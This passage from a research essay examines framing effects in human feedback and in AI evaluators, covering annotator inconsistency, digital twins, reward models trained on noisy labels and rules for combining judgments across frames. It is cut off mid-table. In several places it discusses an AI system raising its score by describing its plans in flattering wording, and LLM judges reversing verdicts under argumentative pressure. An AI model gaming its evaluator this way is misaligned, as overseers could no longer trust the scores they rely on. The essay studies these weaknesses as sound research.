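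Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They picked these pairs because the ratings conflicted, so the shares do not show how common each type is in the whole dataset. The classifiers also labeled all 18 inconsistencies on generic exchanges as non-attitudes because they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. But the annotator who rated "Hello" may have had a stable opinion that the reply was fine and not known what number to give it. If asked to choose between that reply and a rude one, the annotator would probably have rejected the rude one every time.

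None of the PRISM pairs tests framing, since the wording was the same. PluriHarms comes closer. It contains three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent apart from their wording:

| What both prompts ask about | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding the safety systems of a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
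| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| The education of executives at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Individual annotators were about as inconsistent on the reactor prompts as on the app prompts, but the average rating changed much more between the reactor prompts. It fell by about 15 points, so the changes mostly went in one direction, as in a typical framing effect. One annotator rated the first reactor wording 100 and the second 0. In the app pair, more than a fifth of annotators changed their ratings by over 30 points, but the changes nearly cancelled out. These changes could be random, or different people could be sensitive to different words. A model of the average annotator would need to reproduce a framing effect only for the reactor prompts, while a digital twin of an individual annotator might need to reproduce one for both pairs.

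The prompts are not perfectly equivalent either. One reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, which an engineer might consider worse. One Goldman Sachs prompt is about executives in general and the other is about the chief executive. Annotators in PluriHarms also never rated the same prompt twice, so there is no baseline for how much their ratings would have varied without a change in wording.

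Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of reworded prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. They also report that about 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because such a large average shift would normally require more than two of the 15 people to change their ratings that much. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the size of the effect.

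### What happens when developers remove inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that, across PluriHarms as a whole, removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points.

The second number needs correcting. The 13 points are the difference between the average rating from the more consistent half of annotators and the average from the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half moves the overall average by only half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

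The flips are also difficult to interpret. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on each prompt. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some of these prompts were presumably so close to an even split that any change in the panel could flip the verdict.

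Ghafouri and colleagues measure an annotator's inconsistency on a theme, such as privacy, by dividing the variance of their ratings on all the prompts on that theme by the variance expected from random sets of the same person's ratings. This measure has little to do with framing. Someone who rates a question about public records at 20 and a request for help with stalking at 90 will look less consistent than someone who rates both at 90. The more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as evidence that unstable judgments are more permissive. It could also mean that their measure counts careful distinctions within a theme as instability.

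If so, filtering annotators this way would mostly select strict ones, and whoever sets the threshold would decide how strict the AI system should be. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily use them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

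### Annotators who defend a choice they did not make

Wu tested how firmly annotators hold the preferences they record. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some comparisons, Wu showed participants, on a new page, the response they had supposedly chosen and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per participant, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Participants did not detect 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 reported none.

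This is called choice blindness. It is not a framing effect, because the swap came after the choice and replaced the response rather than changing how the same response was described. The experiment is relevant because people who do not notice that their preference has been reversed probably did not hold it very firmly, and different wording might have reversed it too.

The justifications suggest that the 91% figure somewhat overstates how weak the preferences were. In 34.5% of the swaps, the participant's reasons fitted the response they had chosen, so they seem to have remembered it but not objected to the swap. In 21%, the reasons fitted the response that had been swapped in. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of a different answer that called Lucifer a planet. In another 35.5%, the justification was too vague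 to match to either response. Nine participants also noticed the manipulation without objecting to any swap. They described it in a questionnaire afterwards, and may have assumed at the time that the website had made a mistake.

Language models coded most of the justifications, and the page showed only one response, whereas real annotation software often shows both. Wu therefore cautions that the rate of undetected swaps in ordinary annotation may differ.

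### Changing annotators' answers on purpose

Developers can also use the annotation task to steer people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with a simple driving game, in which a vehicle loses a point for every move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. People compared short stretches of driving and said which they preferred. They could choose the stretch that earned more points or the one that departed less from the best possible driving. These methods can give different answers, for example when one vehicle collects more points during the stretch but the other makes better moves towards the goal.

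A reward-learning algorithm has to assume that people use a particular method to choose their answers, and it learns the wrong values if that assumption is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the assumption. They showed some participants the relevant calculations, trained others to follow a particular method, and changed only the question for a third group. Both showing the calculations and training people brought answers close to the intended method. In a follow-up experiment, trained people had to apply a method to a new task, and the answers of those using one of the methods did not fit it, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. Changing the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some combinations of method and setting.

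Only the change of question resembles a framing effect, and even that is debatable, since people asked about good decisions may be judging something different from people asked about good results. The experiments also concern sequences of actions, whereas most feedback on chatbots is about single replies, for which the different methods largely coincide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend their changes to affect only how people express their underlying values, which assumes that those values exist before anyone asks. Even if they do, a faithful model of trained annotators predicts what people say after learning the developer's rule, and untrained people might answer differently.

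D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that collecting feedback is a form of survey research, because developers elicit, filter and combine human judgments. They find that current practice falls short of that field's standards in how developers define the population, whether their questions measure what they should, and how they combine and interpret the answers. The comparison seems especially apt for framing. A careful survey report gives the exact question alongside the results, but a label that marks a reply as chosen doesn't record the question, the scale or the order of the replies.

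### Which judgments depend most on framing

Ordinary feedback may still be mostly sound despite these effects. If one reply answers the question and the other repeats it verbatim, hardly any change of wording or layout will make an attentive person prefer the second. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that stable preferences probably support many comparisons in which one response is clearly better. The Goldman Sachs prompts fit this view, since 89% of annotators rated the two harmless questions within 15 points of each other, even though the questions differed slightly.

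This defence probably holds when one response is clearly better, but many comparisons are closer than that. Wu drew the response pairs from a widely used public dataset released by Anthropic, and participants agreed with its existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The dataset's creators had reported about 63% agreement between their own researchers and the annotators. This disagreement suggests that many of the pairs are close enough for a small influence to flip the label, though it does not prove that any one person would change their mind in another frame.

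Framing is therefore likely to matter most when two responses are nearly equal in quality, or when each is better by a different standard, such as when one is cautious but unhelpful and the other is helpful but risky. Judgments about harm, political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice are often like this. They also lack a correct answer that could reveal the influence of the wording. When a correct answer does exist, as in mathematics, developers can pair right and wrong solutions automatically, without an annotator. If developers automate more of these comparisons, a larger share of the remaining human feedback will consist of the judgments that are easiest to sway.

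## Whether reward models and simulated people reproduce human framing effects

Developers often don't specify whether their evaluator model should have framing effects, so it may reproduce those of the people it represents, lack them, or have others that those people don't share.

To tell these cases apart, let D be the change in people's judgment between two frames and D′ the change in the model's prediction. The model copies the effect if D′ is close to D, and lacks it if D′ is close to zero. If D′ has the opposite sign, is much larger than D, or is substantial where people show no effect, at least part of the effect comes from the model. The ratio D′/D is the fraction k from the earlier trade-off between accuracy and immunity, except that k can now be negative or above 1. A model can copy one framing effect and lack another, so one value of k will rarely describe it.

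### What the digital twins reproduced

Toubia and colleagues built their digital twins by giving a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, the text of each person's survey answers. The model then predicted the person's withheld answers to 16 experiments on judgment and choice and a study of prices. For questions with two options, accuracy was the share of predictions that matched the person's answers. For scales, it was 1 minus the distance between the predicted and actual answers, divided by the scale's range.

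The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people who answered the same questions again a few weeks later. That is about 88% of the human figure, but this ratio overstates the twins' performance because random answers scored 59.2%. On a scale where random guessing is 0% and people's own consistency is 100%, the twins reached 56%. Other models and other ways of presenting the survey answers gave accuracies between 68% and 72%.

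The twins reproduced the framing effect in the disease problem, preferring the gamble more strongly when the wording mentioned deaths. They also reproduced one of two anchoring effects. Their estimates of the height of the tallest redwood tree moved towards the number they had just seen, but 98.8% of them correctly answered that 54 African countries belong to the United Nations, whatever the anchor.

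The twins were much less like people in other experiments. One question described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. Psychologists call this omission bias, because people seem to mind a death caused by acting more than one caused by not acting. It is not a framing effect, since the two deaths come about differently, and some people would defend it as a moral principle. In another task, the twins always chose the strategy most likely to win, while only about 30% of people did. People also tend to continue with something because they have already paid for it, but in an experiment on this sunk cost effect, the twins showed the reverse.

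Toubia and colleagues report whether the twins reproduced each effect, but not how large it was. With a sample of 2,058, even very small effects can be statistically significant. If half of the twins saw each wording of the disease problem, a difference of d = 0.09 would be significant, although the large replication found d = 0.60 in people. Twins showing about a seventh of the human effect could therefore count as having reproduced it.

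### Famous experiments and unfamiliar ones

The disease problem is also a poor test because textbooks and papers have described it for decades. A language model can reproduce the published result without having learned anything general about how people respond to gains and losses.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 further studies, many with new questions, on people from the same panel and compared their answers with those of their twins on 164 outcomes. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, calculated across people for each outcome, averaged 0.20. The twins' average accuracy was 74.8%, but the language model scored 73.4% without any information about the person. Most of the twins' advantage over random answers, which scored 62.9%, therefore came from what the model predicts for people in general.

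Peng and colleagues also tried other language models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best configuration used GPT-4.1 and reached a correlation of only 0.23. Some of the problem probably lies in the survey answers, because even a conventional statistical model, trained separately for each outcome on up to 650 people's actual answers, stayed below 0.29.

The twins also tended to be what Peng and colleagues call hyper-rational, meaning better informed and more consistent with formal standards of good reasoning than the people they represented. For example, they did not show the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly inferior version of it is added, or the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it falls in the middle of the range.

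People often stay with whichever option applies unless they opt out. The twins showed a strong default effect of this kind in a classic published experiment, but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the model probably learned the classic result from its training text. If the same is true of the disease problem, a twin could appear faithful in the best-known test of framing and still miss the effect when someone describes a hospital plan in terms of deaths.

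Peng and colleagues asked 68 respondents, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for both people and twins. The human effect fell within the statistical range of their predictions in all five, but the twins' effect fell outside it in three. A designer who relies on intuition about human framing effects may therefore be wrong about the model's.

### A correction that nobody chose

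The results also depend on which language model simulates the twins. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from the same people's survey answers using six other models. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 experimental effects. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced the most, but none of the three DeepSeek models reproduced the framing effect. Their twins remained risk-averse under both wordings.

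Overall accuracy gave no hint of this difference:

| Who answers | Average accuracy | Framing effect in the disease problem | Refused the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people, a few weeks later | 81.7% | Yes | 45% |
| Twins using GPT-4.1-mini | 71.7% | Yes | 4.0% |
| Twins using DeepSeek V3-0324 | 72.0% | No | 1.3% |
| Twins using DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.9% | No | 9.4% |

A developer who picked the most accurate of these models would have removed the framing effect without meaning to. In the earlier calculation, average accuracy barely distinguished a faithful model from an invariant one. The developer's choice would be a real example of that problem, although these models also differ in many other ways.

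The developer would in effect have applied a correction. The DeepSeek twins stay risk-averse even when the wording mentions deaths, so their answers match the majority view under the lives-saved wording and contradict the majority view under the other. A correction could be based on one fixed frame, but somebody should have a reason for choosing that frame. Here the choice resulted from whatever in the model's training made it cautious, and nobody decided that the lives-saved wording shows what people really think.

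Accidental corrections are easier to accept for some questions than others. A twin that gives the true number of African countries in the UN replaces an uninformed guess with a fact. This is unfaithful, but a designer who wants good decisions may welcome it. Refusing the vaccine is harder to dismiss as a mistake. If some people refuse because they think causing a death is worse than allowing one, the twins have replaced those people's moral view with a different one.

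Zhang and Ma suggest that training may be responsible, since developers reward language models for helpful, coherent and correct answers, which could suppress the intuitive errors these experiments measure. They did not test this explanation, but they propose comparing models before and after this training, and replacing well-known facts with fictional ones so that a model cannot retrieve the answer.

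### Framing effects that come from the model

A model without the human framing effect may still respond to wording in other ways. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested 14 language models as judges of text. They asked each model the same question in positive and negative forms, such as whether a comment is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A consistent judge answers yes to one and no to the other. The questions covered toxicity, truthfulness, grammar, and whether a response gives usable help towards a prohibited goal.

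Every model gave contradictory answers some of the time. The average rate ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66.3% for the smallest Llama model, while random answers would be contradictory half the time. Larger models generally did better, though not always, so later models may improve further. One Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave contradictory answers to 70.9% of the toxicity questions, compared with 5.7% for a version half its size.

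Hwang and colleagues did not ask people these questions, so their results do not show directly whether the models were copying a human tendency. The errors suggest that the models were not all copying the same one, because the Llama models leaned towards yes and the OpenAI models towards no, by at most about two and a half percentage points.

A different party also controls this kind of framing. In the hospital example, the AI system could influence the judge through its description of the plan. Here the change is in the wording of the question, which the developer normally writes. A developer could ask both forms of the question and look for contradictions, but that would not reveal whether the judge responds to the wording of the plan itself.

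Pressure after a verdict can also sway these judges. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better response in 100 pairs. When they repeated the question, only 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. But when a follow-up message argued for the rejected response, 49% of verdicts reversed. Messages claiming that outside experts disagreed were the most effective, reversing 74%.

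The 49% figure needs some caution. In another test, Dutta and Moharir chose which response to argue for without regard to the judge's first verdict, and 19.4% of verdicts changed. If arguments for the rejected response had worked 49% of the time, and arguments for the chosen one had changed nothing, the judges would have finally picked the response argued for in about 75% of cases. They did so in 49.4%, slightly less often than after a neutral request. The pressure made verdicts unstable, but in this test it did not move them toward the response the messages argued for.

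An argument from supposed experts adds a claim to the facts, so it is not a frame. But the experiment still shows a problem with checking an evaluator model by asking it the same question twice. Repeating a question is a useful test of human annotators, who might forget or click carelessly. A language model can pass that test almost perfectly and still change its verdict when something irrelevant in the conversation changes.

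Wu found that language models were often better than human annotators at rejecting false claims about their own choices, but gave in easily to simple disagreement. The annotators overlooked 91% of swaps in which a response they had rejected was presented as their choice. When Wu similarly told 15 language models that they had preferred the other response, nine accepted the claim in at most 1.5% of cases. But when a user correctly stated the model's choice and then said that the other response was much better, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Resistance to false claims was also fragile in some models. DeepSeek-R1 accepted them 1.5% of the time when the conversation included its original reasons, and 51.7% of the time when those reasons were removed.

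### When the choice stays fixed and the probability moves

Whether a model shows a framing effect can depend on which of its outputs is used as the score. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that software can call to choose between options. Jev returns its choice and a probability for each option. The researchers collected 41,500 responses, including 2,000 on framing, in late September and early October 2026.

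In the original framing task, Jev chose the certain option in 100% of responses in the gain frame and 97% in the loss frame, compared with 72% and 22% for people. Its choices therefore showed almost no framing effect. But the probability it gave to the gamble was 34 percentage points higher in the loss frame, rising from about 5% to about 40% when estimated from its reported confidence. Its choices hardly changed because this probability usually stayed below 50%.

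If a developer used only Jev's choices, an AI system would gain little by switching to the loss frame. It would gain 34 points if the developer used the probabilities as scores, which seems natural because they contain more information. Testing only the choices would not have revealed this gain.

Imperatrice and colleagues also wrote a new version of the task, in which the effect reversed. The loss frame lowered the probability of the gamble by about 11 points, while Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses. Without human answers to the new version, it is hard to rule out that people would reverse too, but nothing in prospect theory predicts it. More likely, only the familiar version prompts something like the published result.

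Another of their tasks shows how misleading success on a famous problem can be. People often judge it more likely that someone has a certain job and belongs to an activist group than that the person has the job at all, even though the combination can't be more likely than the job alone. Jev answered the well-known version of this problem correctly in all 500 responses and an adapted version incorrectly in all 500. The order of the answer options also affected Jev. In a choice between two programmes for reducing risk, the share of responses favouring the one that prevented more harm fell from 99.6% to 65.6% when it was listed first.

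Jev was giving its own judgments and was not told to predict a person's. These results therefore show what a developer would get by using such a model in place of human judges, but they don't measure how well anyone could train it to imitate them.

### What reward models learn from inconsistent labels

Reward models learn from human labels directly, so they have a more obvious route to human framing effects. The usual method assumes that the probability of annotators preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the replies' scores:

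P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose two replies state the same facts, but 60% of annotators prefer the one worded in terms of lives saved. To fit these labels, a Bradley-Terry reward model must score that reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the wording has a similar effect elsewhere, the model will learn to give other replies a similar bonus for using it. This bonus would improve the model's accuracy on labels from the same annotators, because it helps predict their choices.

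Random errors, by contrast, shrink the difference between two replies' scores without changing which reply ranks higher, provided fewer than half the labels are swapped. If a share s of the labels is swapped at random, a preference held by a share P of annotators appears in the data as s + (1 − 2s)P. For example, if 80% prefer reply A, the difference in scores should be ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. With 22% of the labels swapped, only about 67% of all labels favour A, and the difference falls by about half.

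This roughly fits the halving that Wu found at about 16% swapped labels in the smaller reward model and 33% in the larger. The smaller model still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly with 30% of its training labels swapped.

Wu's swaps also show that training on unreliable labels can strengthen a model's response to presentation. In the smaller model, the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. Because the swaps were random, they cannot have made the annotators prefer longer replies. The model seems to have relied more on length as the labels became less informative about quality. If framing makes annotators inconsistent in ways the training data do not record, a reward model might likewise reward length more than the annotators do.

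To test how swapped labels affect an AI system's outputs, Wu used the smaller model's reward scores to pick the best of up to 64 candidate replies to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels then rated the picks. The more labels had been swapped, the less the selection improved the replies. With half of them swapped, it did no better than picking at random, as expected, because such labels contain no information about which reply people preferred. The scores from the faulty reward models still rose as the number of candidates grew, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 32. Rising scores are therefore no evidence that the replies have improved, and a system that only found higher-scoring wording would also produce rising scores.

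### Comparing the framing effect in people and in the model

To support a claim that an evaluator model is faithful, researchers need to compare D and D′ directly, giving the same two descriptions to people and to the model. They should test the same model output that will later serve as the score, and include scenarios that do not appear in well-known papers.

The results for Jev give a rough idea of what such a comparison looks like, using figures from the original human experiments:

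| What changes | Change in people | Change in Jev | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain frame to loss frame, share choosing the gamble | 50 points | 3 points | 0.06 |
| Gain frame to loss frame, probability of the gamble | 50 points | 34 points | 0.69 |
| Anchor of 3 to anchor of 9, length of a prison sentence | 2.53 months | 0.30 months | 0.12 |

The anchors were the sum of two dice, mentioned before a shoplifting case. The human figures come from a 2006 study of legal professionals, so the comparison in that row is loose. The choice of human figure also matters for the disease problem. Using the gap of about 28 points from the large replication, k for Jev's probabilities would be 1.2 instead of 0.69, so the model would overreact to the frame. The human figure has to come from the people the model is supposed to represent, preferably at about the same time.

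A faithful model has to match the human figure in each frame, not just the gap between frames. Even if Jev's probabilities had risen by exactly 50 points, from 5% to 55%, they would have been 23 points too low in both frames. The quantity k only shows how much a system can gain by switching between frames.

Framing effects in twins and people should be compared in percentage points or scale points, not Cohen's d. Cohen's d divides the difference between framings by the spread of the answers, and Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Twins could therefore shift less than people and still have the same d.

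With the 1981 percentages, a test of this kind would estimate D with a margin of error of roughly 10 points using about 150 people per frame, or about 4 points using 1,000. That is enough to distinguish a model with the full human effect from one with half of it, and Toubia and colleagues have already published data on about that scale. Testing a weaker framing effect would take more people, because the same margin of error would be a larger share of the effect.

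A digital twin also has to be tested against the individual it simulates. Suppose 50% of people switch to the gamble in the loss frame, and so do 50% of the twins, but which twins switch is unrelated to which people do. The twins would match the population's framing effect exactly, yet half of them would be wrong about whether their own person switches. Detecting this requires data from people who have answered in both frames, with some questions repeated in the same frame to measure how often answers change anyway.

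## Corrections that combine a person's answers across frames

If a designer knows, or can predict, how people judge the same facts in several frames, a correction can combine those answers into one result that applies in every frame. The designer needs a list of frames and a rule for combining the answers, but no theory of why wording changes people's judgments. Economists have worked on such rules because they usually infer what is good for people from what people choose, and framing effects make those choices contradict each other.

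### Judging everything in one frame

The simplest rule is to pick one frame, restate every set of facts in it, and use the predicted judgment of the restated version as the score. For example, a hospital could require every plan to give its outcomes as numbers of deaths. An AI system would then gain nothing by describing its plan in terms of survivors, because the evaluator model would read only the version with deaths. But the score depends on which frame is picked, so support for the gamble in the disease problem can come out at 28% or 78%. Stating the numbers of both survivors and deaths does not guarantee neutrality, because one of them has to come first, and DeKay still found a framing effect between complete descriptions.

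Restating is harder when the outcomes can't be counted. A plan to move elderly patients from hospital wards to their own homes could be described as giving them "independence" or as leaving them "without supervision". Whoever restates the plan has to choose the wording, and if an AI system under evaluation does it, the system regains some of the influence the rule was meant to remove.

### Averaging over frames

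Another rule sets the score to a weighted average of the judgments in every listed frame. The designer has to fix the weights in advance, because an AI system could otherwise change them by using its preferred frame more often.

Equal weights give 53% in the disease problem, but this figure depends on how finely someone has divided up the list of wordings. Suppose the list contains one wording about lives saved and four slightly different wordings about lives lost, each of which produces 78% support. The equally weighted average is then 68%, although nobody's judgment has changed.

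Small changes in the weights can also change which option ranks first. In the earlier hospital example, approval of the first plan was 60% in plain wording and 65% in the most flattering wording. Approval of the second plan was 50% in plain wording and 75% in the most flattering wording. With equal weights, both plans average 62.5%, so any extra weight on the flattering wording puts the second plan ahead.

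Averaging also pulls results towards 50%, as Goldin and Reck (2018) illustrate with a referendum in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. If officials randomly give half of the voters one wording and half the other, voters who follow the wording split evenly. Suppose 30% of voters follow the wording, and 70% of the rest, whose votes don't depend on it, support the proposal. The proposal then gets 49% of the vote from these steady voters and 15% from the others, or 64% in total. It would fail if it needed two thirds of the vote, even though more than two thirds of the steady voters support it.

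### Taking the lowest approval

A more defensive rule scores each option by its lowest approval in any listed frame. Flattering descriptions can't raise this score, because the least favourable description determines it. In the hospital example, the first plan scores 60% and the second 50%, the same ranking as in plain wording. In the disease problem, the gamble scores 28%.

The sure programme's approval is 72% when the wording mentions lives saved and 22% when it mentions lives lost, so its score, the lower of the two, is 22%. The gamble's score is 28%, and together the two scores add up to only 50%. If the designer accepts only options that score above 50%, both programmes fail. If the designer picks the higher score, the gamble wins, even though 28% looks like a clear rejection.

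This rule gives a lot of power to anyone who can add frames to the list, because a single unfavourable description can get a plan rejected, however many favourable ones there are. The rule also penalises options that researchers have tested in more frames. Suppose true approval of a plan is 50% in every frame, and researchers estimate it from a separate sample of 100 people per frame. By chance alone, the lower of two estimates will average about 47%, and the lowest of ten will average about 42%.

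### Ranking options only where every frame agrees

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a rule they call unambiguous choice. Option x ranks above option y if, in every frame that counts, the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person chooses x in one frame and y in another, the rule leaves the two options unranked.

One can picture this as a different "self" deciding in each frame. If each self has consistent preferences and could face any set of options, x ranks above y only when every self prefers x to y. Bernheim and Rangel reach this result without assuming that people contain several selves.

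They defend the rule on two main grounds. It can't produce a cycle, such as a above b, b above c and c above a, however erratic the person's choices are. It also never overrules a choice, meaning that if a person picks an option in any frame that counts, no other available option ranks above it. Every other ranking that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs. In a later article, Bernheim proves the stronger result that unambiguous choice is the only ranking that contains no cycles, puts x above y whenever the person never chooses y when x is available, and never overrules a choice that counts.

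However, an evaluator model usually has to output a score, and this rule outputs a partial ranking, which scores can't always represent. In an example from Bernheim and Rangel, someone picks a from a and b, b from b and c, c from a and c, and a from all three. The rule puts a above b and b above c, but leaves a and c unranked because the person has chosen each of them when the other was available. Any scores that put a above b and b above c must also put a above c, which the person's choices don't support.

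A designer could avoid this problem by training only on the pairs that the rule ranks. But the AI system would then get no guidance on the pairs where people's answers depend on the wording, and these may include the most contested decisions. If the designer ranks those pairs with a second rule, the correction for framing comes from that rule.

A partial answer is sometimes enough to make a decision. Bernheim gives the example of a man with football tickets who would sell them for no less than $50 in some frames and no less than $60 in others. Going to the game is then worth between $50 and $60 to him. A policy that gave him the tickets would clearly benefit him if it cost less than $50 and clearly would not if it cost more than $60. Between those amounts, the answer is uncertain. In the disease problem, however, support for the gamble ranges from 28% to 78% depending on the frame, so a designer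 can't tell from the range whether a majority favors it.

The rule is also sensitive to careless answers. Suppose someone firmly prefers x but picks y by mistake 5% of the time. If the designer asks once in each of ten frames, there is a 40% chance of at least one mistake, and a single mistake would leave x and y unranked. With real data, the designer has to replace "never" with a threshold such as "less than 10% of the time", and the choice of threshold affects how many pairs the rule can rank.

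Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking a person which of two conflicting answers should count just produces another choice, made under its own conditions. Adding it to the original choices can leave the ranking as it was or remove comparisons, but it can't add any. To get a definite answer, the designer has to throw out one of the original choices, and so needs a reason to give the later choice priority. The person might also answer differently if asked about that priority, and there is no obvious point at which to stop asking.

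### Counting only consistent choosers

Goldin and Reck take a different approach, which is to look for people whose choices don't depend on the frame and to use only their answers. This sounds as if it would require asking everyone twice. Their method works even if each person answers in only one frame, provided that four assumptions hold:

- Frame separability: a person's preference between the options does not depend on the frame. This would fail if the two wordings conveyed different facts.
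- Frame exogeneity: the frame a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose in either frame. Random assignment makes this true.
- The consistency principle: anyone who would choose the same option in both frames really prefers that option.
- Frame monotonicity: if the frame changes people's choices, it moves all of them in the same direction.

Let q₀ be the share choosing the gamble when the wording mentions lives saved, and q₁ the share when it mentions lives lost. By monotonicity, anyone who takes the gamble in the first wording would also take it in the second, so 28% of people always choose it. Likewise, the 22% who take the sure programme when the wording mentions deaths would take it in either case. The remaining 50% switch. The share of consistent choosers who prefer the gamble is therefore

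q₀ / (q₀ + 1 − q₁) = 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.22) = 56%

This majority is rather uncertain. Only half of the students count as consistent, and Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) shows that estimates become less precise as that share shrinks. Its formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 66% for the 1981 samples of 152 and 155 students, so the true majority among consistent choosers could well have favoured the sure programme.

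Monotonicity is also doubtful. In Tversky and Kahneman's lottery experiment, 21 of 205 people switched in the unexpected direction, although some may have answered carelessly. If 10% of people did this in the disease problem, only 18% would always choose the gamble and 12% always the sure programme, so 60% of consistent choosers would prefer the gamble. If 22% did, all consistent choosers would prefer it. Goldin and Reck show that ignoring such people always pulls the estimate towards 50%. If monotonicity is the only assumption that fails, the 56% estimate is therefore a minimum, apart from sampling error.

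The consistency principle is harder to check because it concerns mistakes that people make in every frame. If many respondents misjudge what a one-third probability means, whichever wording they read, they will choose consistently and the method will count their mistake as a preference.

### From consistent choosers to everyone else

If people who switch have no real preference, as some psychologists believe, a designer can reasonably stop at 56%. If they do have one, the designer still has to find out what it is. Let s be the share of switchers who really prefer the gamble. Support in the whole population is then

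28% + 50% × s

Since s could be anything from 0 to 100%, support could be anywhere from 28% to 78%. These are the figures under the two fixed frames, so the four assumptions have not narrowed the range. Without monotonicity, the range widens to 6–100%.

If switchers have the same preferences as consistent choosers, 56% of all respondents prefer the gamble. But people may be consistent because they care more about the decision. If those who prefer the gamble tend to feel more strongly than those who prefer the sure programme, the wording will sway fewer of them, and they will be overrepresented among the consistent choosers.

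Goldin and Reck suggest testing this by changing how easily the frame sways people without changing what they prefer, for instance by giving them more time. They illustrate this with invented figures for a company that wants to use its customers' data. Under ordinary conditions, 40% of customers allow this if they have to opt in and 65% if they have to opt out. By the formula above, 75% of customers are consistent, and 53% of those prefer to share their data. Under better conditions, the shares allowing it are 45% and 50%, so 95% of customers are consistent, but only 47% of those prefer to share. The share falls because only a quarter of the additional 20% who became consistent want to share. Relying on the first group of consistent customers would therefore have given the wrong majority preference for the 95%.

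Their main application uses data from a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up to join the firm's pension plan. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically, at a contribution of 3% of salary, unless they opted out. Participation was 49.1% under the old policy and 85.9% under the new one. The default counts as a frame in the broader sense economists use, which isn't limited to descriptions, because employees could choose either option under both policies.

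By the same calculation as before, 49.1% of employees would always enrol, 14.1% would never enrol, and 36.8% would follow the default. That makes 63.2% consistent, and 77.7% of them prefer to enrol. What this implies for all employees depends on the further assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| The default may move some people the opposite way | 35.0% to 100% |
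| The default moves nobody the opposite way | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| In addition, consistent employees are at least as likely to prefer enrolling as those who switch | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| In addition, employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences whether or not they switch | 75.0% |
| In addition, employees override the default when enough is at stake for them | 69.2% |
| In addition, all switchers have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% |

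Each of the last four rows adds its assumption to the second row alone. Goldin and Reck doubt the last row's assumption because groups with more consistent employees also contained more who preferred to enrol. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Among consistent employees, the higher-paid were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. Counting only consistent employees therefore overrepresents the well-paid. An evaluator model built this way could have a similar bias if consistency in the judgments it predicts also depends on income or education.

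The estimated preferences seem to reflect real differences in what employees stood to gain from enrolling. The firm added 50 cents to each dollar an employee contributed, up to a limit, but employees kept this money only if they stayed for two years. Groups whose members tended to leave earlier had weaker estimated preferences for enrolling. Still, some employees who never enrolled may have given too little weight to the future under both policies, and the method would count that as a preference too.

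### Opposite majorities from the same answers

The pension data support enrolment under nearly every assumption, but the disease problem is much less settled. The table below compares all five rules on the 1981 figures and the figures for the Mechanical Turk workers in *Online panels in social science research*. It assumes that the average uses equal weights and that the wording moves nobody the opposite way.

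| Rule | Students in 1981 | Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|
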